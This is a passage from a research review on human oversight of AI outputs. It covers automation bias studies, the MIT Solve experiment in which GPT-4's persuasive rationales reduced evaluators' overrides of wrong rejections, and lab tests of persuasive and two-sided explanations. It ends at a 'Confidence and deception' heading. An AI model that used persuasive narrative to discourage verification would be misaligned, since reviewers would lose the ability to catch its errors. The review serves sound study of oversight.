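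If the engineer assumes that the update caused the payment failure, she might start to see it as a software problem, which makes the disk harder to think of. She might read the slow requests as a sign of bad code and then search only the records of recent software changes. On Koehler's account, a single assumption could lead to all three errors.

However, the people in these experiments produced the explanations themselves, whereas a reviewer reads one that an AI system wrote. Tešić and Hahn, who study explanations and the reliability of their sources, say research has consistently found that giving people an explanation also raises their confidence. But one of the works they cite for this is Koehler's review, which covered people who generated explanations or imagined scenarios.

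Reading another person's idea could have a weaker effect than coming up with one, because the reader has put in less effort, or a stronger effect, because the reader has not had to consider other ideas. The evidence is mixed. In a later experiment by Koehler, some people named the film they thought most likely to win the Oscar for best picture, and others judged a film that someone else had named. The people who had named the film were less confident. Other researchers had found the opposite with different tasks.

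If assuming one possibility causes the problem, assuming a different one should reduce it. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments with 150 participants. One examined how people judge new evidence about a social issue, where they tend to accept findings that support their view and look for faults in the rest. The other examined how people test an impression of someone's personality, where they tend to ask questions whose answers will probably confirm it.

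The researchers prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either through direct instructions or materials that brought the opposite possibility to mind. Both methods reduced the bias and worked better than telling people to be fair and unbiased. The personality experiment is especially relevant to premature closure because it concerned the questions people chose to ask as well as the conclusions they drew.

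This remedy is easier to use when a question has only two answers. A person who supports a policy knows what evidence against it would look like. But if the engineer considers the opposite of "the update caused the failure", she gets only "something else caused it", which doesn't point to the disk. Hirt and Markman studied a related method, in which people explain more than one outcome, and ACH applies a similar idea to a table of explanations. With either method, someone still has to think of the right alternative.

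### Ease of reading and belief

A well-written report might also persuade people because it is easy to read. The evidence for this is weaker than popular accounts of fluency suggest, and its strength depends on what makes the text easy to read. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" to 229 undergraduates on a white screen. The students judged statements in red or dark blue, which were easy to see, to be true more often than statements in paler colours, but the effect was small (about 0.13 standard deviations). A pooled analysis of experiments on repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, found an effect nearly four times as large.

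*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) raises doubts about whether the colour effect exists. In two online studies, people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but did not believe them more. A sudden change from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements also made no difference to belief, although an earlier experiment had found that it did. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with those of published studies, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

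Repetition has stronger support. In *The illusory certainty*, Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) found that repetition also makes people more confident in their judgments of whether a statement is true, regardless of the facts. An AI report that states its conclusion in the title, the summary and the final paragraph has repeated it, even if it offers only one argument.

Schwarz (2023) describes ease as one source of information about truth, which people use under some conditions and ignore under others. Repeated statements seem to gain credibility only when they are mixed with new ones, which suggests that people respond to how easy a statement feels compared with those around it. Someone who reads only polished AI reports may therefore get little extra confidence from the polish of any one of them. Psychologists have reversed the colour effect by first teaching people that the statements in clear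 print were usually false.

Fluency could contribute to anchoring when it increases belief in a stated conclusion. These experiments provide little evidence about the other two errors, because participants judged isolated statements and had no rival explanations to consider and nothing to investigate.

### Is coherence a sign of truth?

Coherence is useful evidence for an investigator, because a true account cannot contradict itself and a real cause usually explains several facts at once. People therefore have no reason to distrust an account just because it is coherent. Jervis made a similar argument about analysts, who he said would lose useful evidence if they ignored how well a report fitted what they already knew.

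The more often false accounts are coherent, the less coherence should count as evidence that an account is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of true accounts and 30% of false ones are coherent. By Bayes' rule, learning that an account is coherent raises its probability of being true from 50% to 75%. If a skilled writer can make 80% of false accounts coherent, the probability rises only to about 53%.

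An AI system is a skilled writer in this sense, but it cannot make every false explanation fit equally well. It can easily write smooth prose about a faulty update, but it will have much more trouble explaining why the errors continued after the engineer removed the update, unless it leaves that fact out. Whether an explanation fits all the evidence therefore matters more than whether the report is consistent with itself, and a reviewer can only judge that fit if she knows what evidence exists beyond the report.

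The AI report on the payment failure resembles the materials in these experiments. It presents the evidence for one cause in the order that events supposedly happened, while the evidence pointing to the disk remains scattered through the logs, much as the defence's evidence was in the group that convicted most often. Like the short fault tree, it omits whole categories of causes, and it may not even have a line for "other problems". It also makes it easy for the engineer to assume, as she reads, that the update was to blame.

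The differences between these experiments and the engineer's case are just as important. The order of sentences in a recording and the choice of outcome to explain carried no information about the truth, whereas an AI system's conclusion usually does. The engineer also knows that an AI system wrote the report and may trust it more or less for that reason, so later experiments on AI explanations are needed to measure the effect directly. Most importantly, the engineer can open the logs, ask the AI system for other causes or test the disk, whereas the students could not examine the car or question the witnesses. These experiments do not show whether a good story would make her less likely to make those checks.

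## The flight simulator experiments on automation bias

Long before language models could write reports, airliners had computers that diagnosed faults and recommended actions to crews in short messages, such as a warning of an engine fire. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA used such messages to study whether people stop checking their instruments when a machine is also monitoring them. Because the messages gave no reasons, these experiments show how much harm a recommendation can do without a narrative to support it.

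### Students with a fallible aid

The best-known experiment is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka described it in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button for each of 100 events, when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who wasn't watching could easily miss the change.

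Half the students had only the map and gauges. The others also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed 12 times. In six cases it did not announce an event, which allowed errors of omission. In the other six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, which allowed errors of commission.

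Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and almost a quarter followed all of them. The table shows the average number of events that each group handled correctly.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
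| Aid right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The comparison is a little rough. When the aid was silent, pressing any button counted as noticing the event. The students without an aid also seem to have received full marks in the third row, because they had no wrong instructions to obey.

Even so, the aid clearly improved the students' overall performance, although it made them much worse when it failed. They got about 11 more events right because of its correct prompts and about six more wrong because of its failures. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, their advantage would have disappeared once it failed about 20 times in 100.

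The students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain their errors. Those who obeyed more wrong instructions were more likely to agree that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the task. This suggests that they had delegated the monitoring to the aid, although they answered after the flights and some may have been making excuses.

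In the payment example, the equivalent of this aid would be a one-line alert that names the faulty update as the cause. Suppose 40% of engineers who see only the alert fail to test the disk, compared with 45% of those who read the full two-page report. The narrative would then account for five percentage points, and delegation could account for much of the remaining 40. The students' error rates are not a baseline for this kind of work, because the students could check a gauge at a glance but had to steer at the same time, whereas an engineer may need an hour to test a disk but has no competing task.

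### Professional pilots

Students flying for course credit had little at stake. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire.

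Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right procedure but did not follow it. Fear of a real fire may have made them hurry, although by their own account shutting down was riskier.

That trial had no group flying with less automation, but Aviation Today also reports a study by other researchers that had one. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose electronic checklist automatically sensed the state of the aircraft.

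Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots often remembered signs of trouble that the simulator had never shown them. Asking a reviewer what she checked is therefore an unreliable way to audit her review, because she may sincerely recall evidence that confirmed the machine's answer even if there was none.

### Not looking, and looking without seeing

A pilot who obeys a false warning may never have looked at the other instruments, or may have looked and trusted the computer more. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of the problem, calls the failure to consult contrary evidence "weak" automation bias and links it to negligence. In the "strong" form, people know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway.

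Skitka tried to separate the two with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices, in which the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied. They usually followed the more reliable source and showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. Another 69 students showed no overall preference in a similar scenario about a car.

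Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than weighing the readings and dismissing them. The scenarios support this only partly, because they gave students the gauge readings in words and put them under no time pressure. They show that people can weigh conflicting evidence sensibly when they don't have to gather it themselves.

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave another possible explanation for many of these errors, based on attention. When people have several tasks to do at once, they give less attention to the one a reliable machine is already doing. They may still look at the right gauge but not take in what it shows because they are thinking about the steering. In some experiments, people accepted a wrong diagnosis even after opening every display they needed to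 refute it.

This makes premature closure harder to measure. A log may show that the engineer opened the disk's error records before she approved the report, but not whether she understood that they contradicted it. A better test would be to ask her what the records showed, or to plant an obvious contradiction in them and see whether she reported it.

Parasuraman and Manzey found these errors among experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove them. An expert knows better what a gauge reading means, but that helps only if she attends to it. Experience can even make attention harder to sustain. If an alarm is right 99 times in 100, a pilot who checks it every time will nearly always find the check unnecessary. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), found that people made more of these errors with consistently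 accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

More recent research is somewhat more favorable to experts. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They found that professional experience was the most important protection against automation bias, but experienced people, including doctors, still made these errors.

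Their review also includes three studies that found no automation bias. In one, people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more likely to follow advice that matched their ethnic stereotypes. In another, 124 police officers seemed to accept advice when it agreed with their own judgment. The most common measure in the reviewed studies, agreement with wrong advice, cannot distinguish people who follow advice because it matches what they already think from people who let the advice decide for them.

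### Accountability, training and a second person

An organisation might try to prevent careless checking by holding reviewers accountable for the result. Mosier and colleagues made some of their pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

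Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with students in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), where those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Holding professional pilots accountable in an experiment may have little effect because they are already responsible for their passengers' lives.

Romeo and Conti go too far when they write that accountability "lacks empirical support". They rely mainly on a 2023 study in which 93 people used an AI system to choose job candidates. Emphasising participants' responsibility did not make them check the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but telling them about its possible errors did.

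Skitka had found something similar in an experiment with 144 students, who flew the simulator either alone or in pairs. The pairs missed about as many events and obeyed about as many wrong instructions as the students who flew alone. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so the experiment did not test a dedicated checker.

Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference either. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did help. Students who received this explanation followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% of those with the usual training and 55% of those told only that they must verify every instruction. But the explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid was silent. A wrong instruction gives people a moment to remember the warning, but they get no such cue when the aid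 is silent or when an AI report never mentions the disk.

### The opposite error

Training people to distrust a machine could also make them reject good advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own judgment to a machine's, even when the machine is known to be more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Skitka reported how many errors the training prevented but not whether it also made students reject correct instructions.

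Kahn and colleagues studied both errors among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who were also aged about 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion came without reasons, but the researchers described its source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

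The main analysis covered the easier pictures, where people could check the AI system's suggestion themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

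The researchers suggest that the cadets' military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this, since people were not randomly assigned to training. The cadets had also chosen a military career, passed a selection process, and all attended an American academy. They took the survey in 2025, whereas the civilians took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In the combined sample, people who knew more about AI were not reliably less likely to follow wrong advice.

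The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even from a source that is sometimes wrong. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill.

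The cadets' response to information about their adviser is a more convincing sign of good judgment. They changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI system or a human. The civilians changed theirs about equally often whatever the researchers told them about testing.

Algorithm aversion, or rejecting correct AI advice, looks much more common, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But they counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials in the analysis is close to the total number of easy pictures that came with AI advice. The figures therefore seem to include many trials in which the person's first answer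 was already right, so they had nothing to change. The researchers say they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Other evidence suggests that people's first experience of a machine affects whether they trust it too much or too little. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who saw an AI system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Explanations from the system did not correct either first impression.

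## A field experiment with AI explanations in screening proposals

The cockpit computers named a fault without giving reasons. In 2024, a team led by Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington tested the effect of adding reasons to a recommendation. They worked with MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs competitions for social enterprises, and asked people to screen real proposals for making health care fairer. Evaluators worked unaided, saw only a recommendation from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, or saw the recommendation with a narrative justifying it. The first two groups provide the comparisons needed to test the effect of the narrative. The team has since published several analyses of the experiment, which reach different conclusions about the quality of the evaluators' decisions.

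### How the evaluators worked

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, April 2025 version) reports an experiment using 48 entries picked at random from the 531 that MIT Solve received for its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. To advance, an entry had to be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the challenge question, use technology, and be good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. MIT Solve's screeners regarded the first and last criteria as subjective, because they depend on opinion or gut instinct, and the other three as objective. The division is rough, since people can disagree about whether a proposal addresses a question.

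GPT-4 judged each proposal on each criterion separately, using examples of MIT Solve's past decisions. It wrote a rationale of about 200 words and gave a score for how likely the proposal was to meet the criterion. If a proposal scored below 75% on any criterion, GPT-4 recommended rejecting it. The researchers call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary", but chose it because MIT Solve wanted to eliminate more than half of the entries. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 proposals and rejecting 28.

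Each of the 228 evaluators worked under two of the three conditions, in random order, and judged 5 to 15 randomly chosen proposals under each. They made 3,002 decisions in total, about 21 per proposal in each condition. Everyone could open the full application, but a timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each one. Of the evaluators, 72 were staff, judges or associates of MIT Solve, and 156 were students or recent graduates, although Wright (2026) calls them all experienced in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a news report on the study.

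### What the reasons added

The table shows how often the evaluators' decisions agreed with GPT-4, according to the April 2025 version.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Unaided | Bare recommendation | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

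The unaided evaluators never saw GPT-4's recommendations, so their 54% agreement with them is the baseline for measuring its influence. Most of the increase above that baseline came from the recommendation alone. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, the recommendation alone raised agreement by 20 percentage points, and the narrative added another 12. On objective criteria, the narrative made no detectable difference. Experts and non-experts responded to rejections in much the same way.

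An evaluator can check the application for a prototype but can't verify from it that a project deserves a reviewer's time, so a confident argument may carry more weight on the subjective criteria. The narrative also had less room to increase agreement on the objective criteria, because evaluators already followed about 80% of those rejections without it. The 12-point effect comes from only some of the 28 rejected proposals, so it may depend heavily on what GPT-4 happened to write about a few of them.

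In three of the four sessions, software recorded the evaluators' mouse clicks. Evaluators who read narratives were more likely to override a rejection on objective criteria if they clicked more. Compared with the trend among unaided evaluators, making 2.7 times as many clicks was associated with one-third higher odds of passing the proposal. For rejections on subjective criteria, evaluators who saw only the recommendation tended to agree with GPT-4 more often when they clicked more. Lane and colleagues suggest that these evaluators were searching the proposal to see why GPT-4 had rejected it, and that those who read narratives didn't need to.

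But evaluators decided for themselves how much to click. Someone who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find support for passing the proposal. In that case, the disagreement caused the extra clicking, and making other people click more would not produce more overrides.

### Three verdicts on quality

The researchers assessed people's decisions by comparing them with experts' ratings of the proposals. In a supplementary analysis in the April 2025 version, evaluators with the bare recommendation selected better proposals than those who had no AI help or who read narratives. Later that year, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than no help. Narratives increased compliance but did not improve decision quality over the bare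 recommendation. In the 2026 version, which Wright quotes, the researchers concluded that bare recommendations improved decisions and narratives did not.

All three versions therefore show no improvement from adding reasons to the recommendation. They differ on whether people who read narratives did better than people with no help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports slightly more reliance and no substantial change in accuracy when people received reasons as well as predictions.

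The 2025 conference paper also reports that evaluators agreed more with narratives that were persuasive and consistent across the five criteria. The researchers think people used coherence as a shortcut, much as jurors do in the story model. But everyone who read a narrative about a given proposal read the same one. GPT-4 may have written its most persuasive and consistent rejections about the weakest proposals, which people would have rejected anyway.

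### Lost overrides

The 2026 analysis highlights good proposals that evaluators rejected. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, four human experts set the standard for which proposals were good. Narratives made evaluators especially likely to follow GPT-4 when it recommended rejection, even when the experts would have advanced the proposal, an effect the researchers describe as suppressing productive overrides.

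Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures for this in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal that the experts rated highly, evaluators overrode the rejection 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, and 40% of the time if they also read the narrative.

This is a very large effect, but it probably comes from very few proposals. In the April 2025 figures, evaluators overrode about 40% of all of GPT-4's rejections when they saw the bare recommendation and about 35% when they read the narrative. If the narrative lowered overrides of wrong rejections by 40 points and made no difference to the others, wrong rejections would have to make up an eighth of the total, or three or four proposals, to produce the overall drop of 5 points. If the narrative also reduced overrides of correct rejections, there would be even fewer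 wrong ones. One unusually convincing rationale could then explain much of the result.

Ayoubi did not say how often evaluators overrode GPT-4 when it was right to reject a proposal, so we can't tell from his figures whether narratives made evaluators worse at telling good proposals from weak ones. Okoone reports that narratives also led evaluators to pass fewer weak proposals. Part of the effect may therefore be that evaluators became stricter, rejecting more good proposals as well as more weak ones. That could leave MIT Solve worse off, because outside judges look again at a weak proposal that passes, but a good one that fails is out of the competition.

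### Did the text replace checking?

The 2026 paper, as Wright quotes it, attributes the lost overrides to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". If this is right, the narratives caused premature closure. The April 2025 data support this only weakly. Evaluators took about the same time under all three conditions, and the differences in how much they clicked could be due to chance.

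The time limit restricted how much those times could differ, but evaluators may still have spent the time differently. Five 200-word rationales take about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The evaluators had two and a half minutes for everything, so anyone who read most of that text had little time left for the application. The text could therefore reduce checking even if it persuaded nobody. The researchers could separate this effect from persuasion by giving another group a neutral text of the same length.

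Lost time alone does not easily explain why narratives increased agreement only on subjective criteria. It may matter more combined with persuasion, if a person has read an argument for rejection and has no time to look for reasons to accept the proposal. Since everyone had the same time limit, the experiment cannot show whether a narrative would have the same effect on an engineer with an hour to test a disk.

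Eye tracking shows more directly what people check. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who received explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. But they did not accept significantly more of the AI system's advice or feel more confident in their decisions. This suggests that explanations can draw attention away from the evidence without making people more likely to follow the advice. However, three participants never noticed the explanations.

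Explanations can also lead people to override a machine more often. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied people who used an AI system's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. These explanations exposed something people could object to, whereas GPT-4's rationales argued for its own verdict. But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they avoided the explanations while still seeking the predictions.

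### Experts as the standard, and a newer model

Nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have improved people's health, so a "wrong" rejection here means one that the experts disagreed with. Such a rejection was not necessarily a failure of GPT-4's judgment, because the researchers deliberately set a strict threshold. A competition that must eliminate half of its entries may have to reject some that experts like.

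The comparison is still useful despite these problems. Evaluators in all three conditions judged the same proposals, so random errors in the experts' ratings would tend to hide differences between the conditions rather than create them. A bias towards leniency shared by the experts and the unaided evaluators would be more serious, since it would make any shift towards GPT-4's recommendations look like a mistake. But GPT-4's recommendations also shifted people's decisions towards its own when they came without explanations, and those decisions improved by the experts' standard.

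More recent systems make it less obvious that human experts should be the standard. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper on reviews of unpublished research. In most cases, former journal editors preferred the AI-written reviews to those by well-paid experts, without knowing which were which. This is evidence about how useful the written feedback is, not about how accurate a decision to pass or reject would be.

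AI systems still differ from experts when they judge ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The judgments of even the best general models agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. Replacing GPT-4 with a newer model therefore might not make the AI's recommendations match those of MIT Solve's experts.

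Newer models are much more capable at other tasks. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) compares scores on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions that human experts answer correctly about 65% of the time. GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. If models have also become even somewhat better at judging proposals, a current model would wrongly reject fewer good ones.

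Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10 of 100 good proposals, and evaluators override 80% of these rejections when they see only the recommendation and 40% when they also see a narrative. They would lose two good proposals without the narrative and six with it. If a better model wrongly rejected only two, the average losses would be 0.4 and 1.2. The narrative would still triple the loss, but the difference would be less than one proposal in 100.

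But the override rates might change. Research on automation bias suggests that people tend to check a machine less carefully when it is almost always right. The World Economic Forum adds that reviewers who hand more of the work to AI have less first-hand knowledge of that work, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

### Analysts with more information and worse forecasts

AI help can also worsen people's judgments without giving them a conclusion to accept. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) examines financial analysts' reports before and after the data company FactSet added an AI tool, Mercury, to its platform in December 2023. Mercury answers questions about financial data and produces charts. The study compares changes in reports that cited FactSet with changes in reports that did not, using 46,853 observations from January 2022 to October 2024. Each observation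 pairs an analyst's report with a company it covered.

After Mercury arrived, reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more distinct sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods than before, relative to the other reports. More of them also appeared within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But the earnings forecasts of the analysts who wrote them became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The decline occurred mainly among analysts who covered complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. It was weak or absent among analysts with lighter workloads.

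To test whether worse information had caused the decline, the researchers trained a statistical model to forecast earnings from the signals in the reports, company data and recent forecasts by other analysts. The model's accuracy did not fall, even when busy analysts did worse, so the information was still good enough for an accurate forecast. The analysts seem to have had trouble using it. Their reports also contained a more contradictory mix of positive and negative signals than before.

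Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not who had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so the later reports may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between analysts. They found no similar changes in reports citing three rival data providers, so an industry-wide trend is an unlikely explanation, but the analysts did not receive the tool at random.

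Overload explains these results better than anchoring does. A narrative like GPT-4's gives its reader one conclusion and the reasons for it, whereas Mercury gave analysts more material, some of it contradictory, and left the forecast to them. The workload pattern is consistent with overload but does not completely rule out anchoring. A busy analyst might stay close to her previous forecast because she has no time to work through the new evidence. If so, forecasts should change less on busy days, even when the new evidence justifies a large revision.

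## Laboratory tests of AI explanations that argue for an answer

The MIT Solve evaluators who read a narrative about a given proposal all read the same one, so the experiment could not show how much GPT-4's wording mattered. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Laura Marusich of the US Army Research Laboratory and three university researchers varied the wording of the explanations. They predicted in advance that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI system more often and judge less accurately, but neither prediction held.

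### Plain and persuasive wording

The researchers recruited 320 members of the public online. Half judged whether students would pass a class, and the other half judged whether people earned more than $108,000 a year. Each participant judged 20 cases using a short table of facts such as age, education and hours of work. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which was right about two-thirds of the time for the students and about three-quarters of the time for the incomes. One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also read an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. For the extreme version, the researchers told GPT-4o to write in a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies".

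In one case, GPT-4o predicted that a 28-year-old manager who worked only 28 hours a week earned more than $108,000. The extreme explanation called her "a beacon of success and prosperity" and presented her short hours as a strategic choice. The neutral explanation listed six considerations in a calm tone, but it still argued for a single answer and discounted her short hours on the grounds that executives often receive bonuses and share options.

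Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed GPT-4o more often when they saw the neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The persuasive explanation seemed to have a similar effect, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The extreme version raised reliance less, perhaps because its exaggerations made readers wary, but Marusich and colleagues report no reliable difference between it and the neutral version. The experiment is good evidence that a plain explanation can increase reliance, but weaker evidence that it does so more than a more forceful one.

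People followed GPT-4o more often, and it was usually right, but they did not become more accurate. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance found that the explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which may explain the result. Accepting more wrong predictions can cancel out the benefit of accepting more right ones, as it did for the compliant reviewer in the hypothetical example of 100 yes-or-no cases.

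People who read the extreme explanations also took longer to decide, even though the clock started only after the text had finished appearing word by word. Some readers may have gone back to the table to separate the facts from the rhetoric. About 23% of the people given persuasive or extreme explanations judged more accurately than GPT-4o, compared with about 31% of the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

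The experiment had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether wrong predictions made people do worse than they would have alone. Participants also had all the evidence on one screen and learned the right answer after every case. An engineer reviewing a fault report rarely has either advantage. Still, the results give little reason to think that a more neutral tone would keep her from being misled by a wrong report.

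### Formats that expose mistakes

Changing what an explanation contains may help more than changing its tone. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, explanations that argued for an answer made people accept many more right answers and a few more wrong ones. The researchers also tested reasoning traces, the long working text that some models produce before they answer, and summaries of those traces, which are closer to what most commercial chatbots display. A third format, the two-sided explanation, argued both for and against the answer. It is similar to AI debate, in which two systems argue for different answers, but simpler.

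The questions came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates because they knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
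|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

The full reasoning trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones just as much as the two-sided explanation did, so the figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped. The trace led people to accept more right answers. The two-sided explanation also led them to accept fewer wrong ones, which matters more when approving a mistake is harmful. Each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgments, so even the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance.

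Palod and colleagues also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased it, but in their results it was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) among those who saw both sides. One-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but they increased the number of right answers accepted by a larger proportion, so false trust fell to 43.9%.

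Two-sided explanations seemed most useful to people who were unsure. Participants who thought they could solve a problem given more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with no explanation. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did worse with two-sided explanations, judging 61.5% correctly, compared with 80.0% with no explanation. These subgroups were small, but an argument against a right answer could plausibly make knowledgeable reviewers doubt what they know.

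People's sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. In 83% of cases, they said a one-sided explanation helped them see how the AI system had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for reasoning traces. Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, while the traces were the answering model's own working. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found its trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful, but more of their judgments were correct when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). Most of the answers whose traces people found unhelpful were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful warning. A system that rewrites its working as smooth prose may remove that warning.

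According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations included sources or contained inconsistencies. Readers can check an explanation against its sources, and an inconsistency gives them a reason to do so.

An AI's explanation can even include a warning that the work it accompanies is inadequate. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), researchers asked 11 language models to write code that would predict which children reported to a welfare hotline were at risk. Some families had received help after a call, so their children's later records looked better than they would have without it. When the researchers gave no guidance, 57% of the five newest models' responses mentioned this problem but did not correct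 it. About three-quarters of those responses included a warning that the code did not estimate what would happen without help. Across this and two similar tasks, only about 1% of the newest models' unguided responses made misleading claims about the code. The researchers did not test whether human analysts would notice the warnings or act on them.

### Confidence and deception

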